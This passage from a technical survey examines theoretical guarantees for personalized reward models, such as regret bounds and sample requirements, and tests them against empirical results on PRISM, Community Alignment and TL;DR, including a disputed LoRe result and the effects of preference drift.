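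Diversity is unnecessary here because the theorem assumes a finite set of users who keep returning. Each user eventually makes enough comparisons for the learner to fit their preferences separately, so regret would stay bounded even if the learner shared nothing between users. Diversity can still affect how quickly the learner finds good features, and it matters for new users, who may value a feature that earlier users ignored.

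No bound of this kind can hold if new users keep arriving. Suppose each newcomer prefers either A or B by 0.85, with equal probability, and the learner has no other information about them. Then the learner loses 0.42 on average in each newcomer's first round, or about 425 in total for a thousand newcomers, however much data it has on other users.

### Regret without a gap

Compactness alone, without C2 or diversity, still gives a weaker guarantee. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the expected number of rounds with regret above $\varepsilon$ is bounded. If a model's rewards are all within $e$ of the truth, its top-ranked response has regret at most $2e$. A model with expected regret of at least $\varepsilon$ must therefore differ noticeably from the truth, and the limiting argument above again gives a positive loss gap. The guarantee covers ordinary classes, such as all weights up to a given length,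 but the bound on the number of rounds grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Total regret can then keep growing. With one user and two responses separated by a gap of $\Delta$, regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta T$ and also at most about $8/\Delta$. The smaller of these limits is largest at a gap of $\sqrt{8/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{8T}$. For 10,000 rounds, that gap is 0.028 and the limit is 283.

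A rate of $\sqrt{T}$ is typical of dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes only which one wins. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, typical worst-case bounds are of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. We can use this rate to compare ways of learning from many users. If $N$ users share $T$ rounds equally and the learner treats them separately, the total is

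$$N \cdot d\sqrt{T/N} = d\sqrt{NT}.$$

If the users belong to $m$ known groups and everyone in a group has the same rewards, the same calculation gives $d\sqrt{mT}$. The table assumes a thousand users, a million rounds and 64 raw features, and omits constants and logarithms.

| What the learner assumes | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards on 64 features | 2,024,000 | 2.02 |
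| Separate weights on 8 known shared features | 253,000 | 0.25 |
| Five known groups | 143,000 | 0.14 |
| One reward for everyone | 64,000 | 0.06 |

These figures leave out the regret from assigning users to the wrong groups. If the learner has to discover the groups, it must first work out which one each user belongs to. This takes roughly $\log T/s^2$ comparisons per user when two groups' choice probabilities differ by $s$ on the pairs it asks about. For $s = 0.2$, that is about 345 of each user's thousand rounds. For $s = 0.1$, it is about 1,400, so the run ends before the learner has reliably sorted the users. A clustered bandit therefore needs a minimum separation between groups for much the same reason that Kang needs one between responses.

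The assumption of identical rewards matters even more. In the earlier example of a group in which 30% of members prefer the other response, the group's policy loses 0.25 per response on average. Over a million rounds, this adds 250,000 to the regret, which is more than the bound for five known groups. The added regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Keeping comparisons on users' devices also makes rewards harder to fit. With least squares, each device could send fixed-size totals from which a server could compute the exact fit. Bradley–Terry choices require logistic regression, for which such totals generally don't exist, so the devices must send gradients repeatedly or the fit must be approximate.

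### Counting wasted questions

Some regret bounds count something other than lost reward. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid asking a user about pairs whose order the user's earlier choices imply. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses automatic checkers to score responses on several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, so each choice shows a trade-off that the user accepts. They assume that the user also accepts any combination of these trade-offs with nonnegative weights. The set of these combinations is called the preference cone.

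Suppose a user once gave up 0.1 in clarity for 0.3 in accuracy, and another time gave up 0.1 in accuracy for 0.2 in clarity. Response A is better than response B by 0.4 in accuracy and worse by 0.1 in clarity. This difference equals 1.4 times the first trade-off plus 0.2 times the second, so it lies in the cone, and the learner can discard B without asking the user. If A were better by only 0.2 in accuracy, neither the difference nor its reverse would lie in the cone, and the learner could learn something by asking the user which response they prefer.

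In each round, the learner samples candidate responses, predicts their scores from features, and discards any that another candidate confidently beats according to the cone. From the rest, it picks the two on which the user's possible priorities conflict most. It then updates the cone and takes one DPO step.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds how often a response in the chosen pair is worse than another candidate according to the current cone. For $p$ features and $d$ attributes, the number of such rounds is, with high probability, at most

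$$\frac{12\,\bar\alpha_T^2\,\kappa\, p}{\Delta^2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{2T}{\lambda p}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the minimum gap between dominated and undominated responses, which plays the same role as in C2, and $\lambda$ is a regularization constant. The constant $\kappa$ comes from a coverage assumption, which is that comparing the chosen pair provides enough information about any better candidate the learner failed to use. When the attribute scores are noisy, the bound grows as $(\log T)^2$ because $\bar\alpha_T^2$ contains another logarithm of $T$. With eight features, two attributes, a gap of 0.1, a noise level of 0.1, a 95% confidence level and the other constants set to 1, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 690,000.

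The share of wasted questions still approaches zero, which is useful if human judgements are expensive. But the theorem counts errors relative to the cone that the learner estimates from the user's noisy choices, so it doesn't bound errors against the user's true preferences. If a user who values accuracy mistakenly picks a less accurate answer, the cone may imply that less accuracy is better. Discarding the more accurate candidates would then not count as an error. Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as a supporting explanation of the filtering step under simplifying assumptions. It gives no rate at which the policy approaches what the user wants.

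## How the guarantees fare on real people's preferences

Personalized reward models often predict real people's choices no better than a single pooled model does. This alone does not refute any theorem, because the data may violate an assumption, the bound may be too loose to be informative at the available sample size, or the method may fail at a step the theorem doesn't cover, such as generating text.

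### Comparisons per person

PRISM records 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a method for learning shared features. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses both PRISM and Community Alignment, which has 15,000 participants from five countries. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on PRISM and TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of Reddit posts.

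The number of comparisons per person depends on how researchers extract and filter them. The last two columns of the table give the two main terms of Park and colleagues' bound for new users, with $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 8$ and constants ignored.

| Data used for fitting | People | Comparisons per person | Error in a user's own weights | Error in the shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 643 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 11 |
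| PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 | about 15 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | 1,232 | 22 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues | 200 | about 135 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 20 | 150 | 0.23 | 9.4 |

The Community Alignment row describes a subsample of English-speaking users with at least 50 usable pairs. The median user had 225 pairs, of which 60% went into training.

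To bring the whole bound down to 0.5, each of PRISM's 1,500 participants would have to make about a thousand comparisons, and each of Community Alignment's 15,000 about 370. In every row, the error in the shared features is the larger problem.

The data violate the conditions of some theorems. Zhong and colleagues' theorem requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, but even TL;DR's most active annotators, with about 5,000 comparisons each, barely exceed $d = 4{,}096$. Park and colleagues' bound is too loose to test on Community Alignment. It allows an error of more than 3 in the shared features, which is much larger than the errors Eldagla and colleagues' results imply. The single shared direction they learned on that dataset predicts 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model they started from.

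PRISM's design also prevents different people from judging responses to the same prompt, so we can't directly observe whether two participants disagree. A learner has to infer disagreement from features, which makes the result depend heavily on realizability.

### How much accuracy personalization could add

If users differ mildly, even perfect knowledge of each one would raise accuracy only slightly. Suppose a pooled model predicts 67% of choices correctly, as on Community Alignment. Let $s$ again be the typical gap between one user's reward differences and the pooled ones. The table shows roughly how many percentage points of accuracy a personalized model could gain if the shared and individual parts follow normal distributions, the eight features are known, and the learner combines them optimally.

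| $s$ | Perfect knowledge | 135 comparisons per user | 15 comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

Experiments on PRISM would therefore usually fail to detect individual differences of 0.5, even if every assumption of the theory held. The Community Alignment dataset is a better test.

### LoRe and its disputed result

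LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) represents each user's reward as a weighted average of several learned rewards. It restricts the weights in the same way as PAL and fits only the weights for a new user.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 40 TL;DR annotators. They learned the rewards from 20 of them and gave LoRe 50 comparisons from each of the other 20. With 100 comparisons per training annotator, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new annotators' choices and a pooled model predicted 60.0%. With 150, LoRe predicted 66.7% and the pooled model 64.3%.

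The gap shrank as the data grew, although more data should make individual differences easier to learn. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with a different language model, and LoRe's lead across all annotators fell from 1.8 to 0.8 points. Some of LoRe's advantage may therefore come from learning shared preferences better when data is scarce.

On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for new users, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model. This gain is hard to reconcile with the theory, because each new user supplied only about four comparisons. Even with perfect knowledge of every user, a 10-point gain would require $s$ to be about 1.1.

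Other researchers have not reproduced this result. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy to this error in private correspondence. The published accuracy was 71%, not 98%, so it is unclear exactly how the error affected it. Rezk and colleagues also describe problems with dataset preparation in the code. Lee and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.0% for LoRe and 60.1% for the pooled model.

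So the reported success on PRISM does not support the low-rank assumption, which is that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few rewards. The failed replications don't refute it either, because they had too few comparisons per user to detect modest differences.

### Separating common and individual preferences

Reward Basis Decomposition addresses this question more directly by splitting each user's weights into a common part and an individual part:

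$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_i).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ contains the 4,096 raw features, $V$ maps weights on the shared features to weights on the raw ones, $\bar w$ is common to everyone, and $\delta_i$ is user $i$'s deviation. Separate penalties keep the common and individual parts small. The weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero after training shows how much the individual part contributes.

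Removing the individual term $\delta_i$ changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation across runs (standard deviation about 0.2). The result was the same when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on $\delta_i$, and when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. By the calculation above, a typical gap of 0.5 would have added about 1.1 points, so this experiment is evidence against individual differences of that size along eight learnable features, but it cannot rule out a gap of 0.25.

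Adapting to new users did not help either. The researchers trained on 140 users, then froze everything except $\delta_i$ and fitted it for 60 others. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with $\bar w$ alone when they used five comparisons per new user, and 0.5 points lower when they used 50. On these new users, $\bar w$ alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. The drop in accuracy from fitting $\delta_i$ also fits simulations by Chen and colleagues, which showed that learning diverse preferences from too few comparisons per user can reduce accuracy.

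Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find individual preferences where they existed. They simulated 60 users who disagreed on 37% of distinct response pairs. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of choices on a test split, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. They also replaced part of the signal in PRISM's features with an artificial preference that half the users held and half opposed. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

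The PRISM check is easier than the real problem because the learner only has to find one direction and then assign each user to one of two groups.

The result also doesn't settle whether the user diversity assumption holds. If all users share the same weights, one feature is enough and the assumption holds for $k = 1$, but there is nothing to personalize. If there are eight features and users barely differ on seven of them, the assumption holds only with a very small constant, which weakens the guarantee for new users.

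One part of the theory holds up well. The statistical bounds apply to error on the kinds of pairs in the log, so two fits can have quite different weights and still make similar predictions. When Eldagla and colleagues trained on two separate halves of 941 Community Alignment users, the fitted directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the two fits' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92 and their accuracies differed by 0.2 points.

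This agreement depends on coverage. A direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%.

Training also converged in this experiment, although slowly. After 1,500 iterations, the average cosine similarity between the common directions learned from different random starting points was 0.82. After 10,000, it was 0.9999, while accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.1%. So stopping early can't explain the missing individual effects, but the agreement between runs doesn't prove that training found the best possible fit.

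### Uncertainty after a few comparisons

A method that accounts for its uncertainty about a user might make better use of small samples. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization represents a new user by a normal distribution instead of a single set of weights. An encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over the user's position in a space of preferences, and the method multiplies these distributions. If each has variance 1, the product of four has variance 1/4. The user's weights on the $K$ shared rewards depend on how close this product is to a learned distribution for each reward.

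The method also makes less confident predictions when the shared rewards disagree. If $\mu$ and $v$ are the weighted mean and variance of their reward differences, the predicted probability is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose one reward scores A 3 points higher than B, another scores A 1 point lower, and the two are weighted equally. The mean difference is 1, which would ordinarily give A a 73% chance of winning. The method also accounts for the variance of 4, which lowers its prediction to 65%.

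On PRISM, Lee and colleagues report 61.6% accuracy for new users, compared with 60.2% for a pooled model, averaged over five runs. With only one comparison from a new user, their method beat PAL, the next best, by 1.9 points. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

But the predictions still contain little information about individual choices. A coin flip has an average log loss of 0.693, and lower is better. On PRISM, the pooled model scored 0.686 and the new method 0.635. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user, the pooled model scored 0.728 and the new method 0.720, both worse than a coin flip. Both models ranked most pairs correctly there but were too confident when they were wrong, and the new method did not improve calibration.

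The 1.4-point gain on PRISM could come from personal information or from training that prevents overconfidence. Removing the adjustment for variance lowered overall accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Giving the method another person's comparisons would be a useful control. Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of test with fitted reward directions and found that a user's own direction did no better than someone else's on PRISM and Community Alignment.

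The reported uncertainty also isn't a confidence guarantee, so it can't replace a pessimistic learner's confidence set. The variance of the combined distribution depends on the variances of the individual distributions, not on how far apart their means are. Ten contradictory comparisons therefore produce as narrow a distribution as ten consistent ones, unless the encoder assigned them larger variances.

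### Reward accuracy and generated text

The experiments above measure how often a model ranks a chosen response above a rejected one. Rezk and colleagues tested whether this accuracy leads to better generated text. They used the rewards for reward-guided decoding, in which a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder picks the token that maximizes

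$$\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + \lambda\, r_i(\text{text so far} + \text{token}).$$

This avoids training a separate policy for each user. Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as how often the chosen response has a higher combined score, summed over the whole response, than the rejected one.

A pooled reward model reached 64.5% accuracy on all the test pairs from new PRISM users. The two best personalized methods, adapted from Shenfeld and colleagues and from PAL, reached 62.7% and 62.5%. LoRe reached 56.5%, or 60.3% with alternating updates.

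The paper's main comparison is less precise because it uses one test pair from each of 139 users. The pooled model scored 77.9% and the best personalized model 74.3%, but the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. In policy accuracy, variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a code for each user from their comparisons, was 1.9 points ahead of the pooled model with the smallest language model and 0.7 points behind with the largest. Neither difference is meaningful with so few pairs.

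Rezk and colleagues also report that reward accuracy barely predicts policy accuracy. The rank correlation between them (Kendall's tau) was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the methods identically. However, each correlation comes from only eight methods, so its standard error is about 0.29 if the rankings are unrelated. The results therefore don't rule out a moderate relationship.

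The evidence from generated text is more informative. Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles, with about 49 comparisons per person. The preferred response is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one comes from a similar abstract. They could then use ROUGE-1 to measure how many words a generated title shares with the real one. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

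| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe with alternating updates | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. The titles' scores are so similar that the decoder may have made little use of either reward. Alternating updates matched the pooled reward's accuracy but produced worse titles on average, and the results varied widely between runs.

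Putting relevant examples in the prompt worked best with models of 3 billion parameters or more. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than using no personal information. The examples show the language model how an author writes, and a method that compresses comparisons into eight weights may lose much of that information.

This is probably a failure of the decoding method rather than of statistical convergence. Most of these reward models learned from complete responses, but the decoder applies them to unfinished ones, which the logged data doesn't include. Rezk and colleagues note that this step introduces errors, but a pooled method designed to score individual tokens didn't solve the problem. These results don't contradict Park and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a policy chosen pessimistically using complete responses, but they show that its guarantee may not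 apply to a system that uses the same reward and needs less computation.

Pref-LaMP also measures only one kind of personalization, how closely text resembles the user's own writing, and real chatbot users may want something else. A pooled model can rank 85% of pairs correctly without knowing the author, perhaps because a title's fit with the abstract matters more than personal style.

### Why some studies find larger gains

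Much of the difference between studies comes from their data. The table compares pooled models with the best personalized method in each experiment. It leaves out Bose and colleagues' disputed PRISM result.

| Study and data | Source of preferences | Pooled accuracy | Best personalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
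| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR | People | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, TL;DR | People | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | People | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | People | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | People | 67% | 67% |

PersonalLLM simulates users by combining the scores of ten existing reward models. In the version shown here, most simulated users agree closely with just one of these models. The users' rewards are exactly low-rank and their choices contain no noise, which suits methods based on shared features. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that LoRe did slightly worse than a pooled model on this data.

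Simulated preferences can also appear under the name of a real dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many users to judge the same responses, so they used a language model to simulate choices for PRISM participants. Rezk and colleagues found 90,450 comparisons in the resulting data, with 50 simulated users judging each of 1,809 response pairs. From the real data, they obtained about 27,000 comparisons with no such overlap. Results on the simulated version provide little evidence about what a method can learn from PRISM's actual participants.

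Rezk and colleagues did find large gains on TL;DR, where the pooled model reached 73.7%, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%. Their data had ten training users with about 2,100 comparisons each, and they describe the preferences as binary and stylistic. The data resemble those that Li and colleagues relabelled so that each annotator always preferred either longer or shorter summaries. If the labels are the same, the result shows that personalization works for a simple artificial disagreement, which would also explain why these accuracies are so much higher than those in the table.

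How much people disagree also matters. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Five real annotators supplied the choices for TL;DR, while the other two datasets used six and eight simulated users. At least one user disagreed with the others about every pair of responses in P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposite preferences by design, and about 49% of pairs in TL;DR. Performance differed between methods by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed.

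Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time. If people make the same choice 90% of the time when asked twice, the best possible prediction is right about 95% of the time, so personalization could improve accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The possible gain could be larger, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the match rate. Even five people choosing at random would match their own majority 69% of the time.

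In these experiments, learning a separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline. Methods that also learned from other people improved on it by up to 6%. This supports sharing information between people, but each dataset had only five to eight users, so the experiments do not test whether thousands of people share a few features.

Newer methods still have modest accuracy. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.2% on PRISM, the highest of the methods it tested, using an average that gives each group of similar users equal weight. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76% in any domain. Larger models didn't always score higher. One reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in all three domains than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. These scores come from different tests, so they can't show whether the methods have improved over time.

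The choice of metric can also create apparent gains. When Rezk and colleagues used the pooled reward model to score text generated under its own guidance, that text scored higher than unguided text 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 rose by only about half a point with the largest model.

Personalization can also damage abilities that the user's comparisons don't test. Dong and colleagues found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. If a user's comparisons contain no dangerous requests, accurate predictions on them are little evidence of how the reward model will score responses to such requests. If the user prefers unsafe answers, perfect convergence could make the problem worse. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests combining the personal reward with a shared safety model, which would change what the policy optimizes.

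### When preferences change

The guarantees in the preceding sections assume that each user's reward stays fixed. If it changes, old comparisons bias the estimate, but discarding them leaves less data.

Suppose a user chose short answers over long ones in 80 of 100 comparisons, but now chooses them only 30% of the time. After 20 new comparisons, the combined data will contain about 86 choices of short answers out of 120. The fitted reward will be 0.93 higher for short answers than for long ones, although the user now prefers long ones by 0.85. The fitted order will change only after about 150 new comparisons. If the system serves the top-ranked response throughout, the user loses about 127 in total reward.

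Using only the latest 20 comparisons would usually correct the order immediately. But for a user whose preferences had not changed, the standard error would be about 2.4 times as large as with all 120.

Gradual change creates an error floor. Let the reward difference between two responses change by $g$ with each comparison, and suppose the learner averages the latest $m$ choices. When choices are close to even, the mean squared error is about

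$$\left(\frac{gm}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{4}{m}.$$

The first term comes from outdated choices and the second from having few choices. The best window is $m = 2/g^{2/3}$. For $g = 0.01$, this is 43 comparisons, and the typical error is 0.37 however long the user stays. Preferences would have to change eight times more slowly to halve that error. With eight features and the same total rate of change, the best window is about 86 comparisons and the error is 0.75. Most PRISM users have far fewer comparisons than this, so at this rate of change, too little data is a bigger problem for them than drift.

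Sharing information could help here, because a learner can update the shared features using everyone's recent comparisons. It still needs recent comparisons from each user to detect a change in that user's weights. If a system asks for feedback once a month instead of once a day, preferences will change more between comparisons, and $g$ will be larger.

Telling drift from ordinary inconsistency requires repeated measurements. Dong and colleagues could not measure consistency for TL;DR because the dataset has no repeated judgements. They expect human consistency to be no higher than 0.9, based on typical survey reliability, and cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they lack strong opinions. Their simulated users are perfectly consistent, so this problem doesn't arise in those datasets.

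Asking each question twice, six months apart, is not enough to show whether someone's preferences have changed. If they give the same answer 80% of the time, their preferences may have drifted, but a person whose chance of choosing one response stays fixed at 89% would also repeat their answer 80% of the time. A study could repeat some questions after a day and others after six months. If agreement is 80% at both intervals, ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain it, whereas a fall from 80% after a day to 65% after six months would be evidence of drift.
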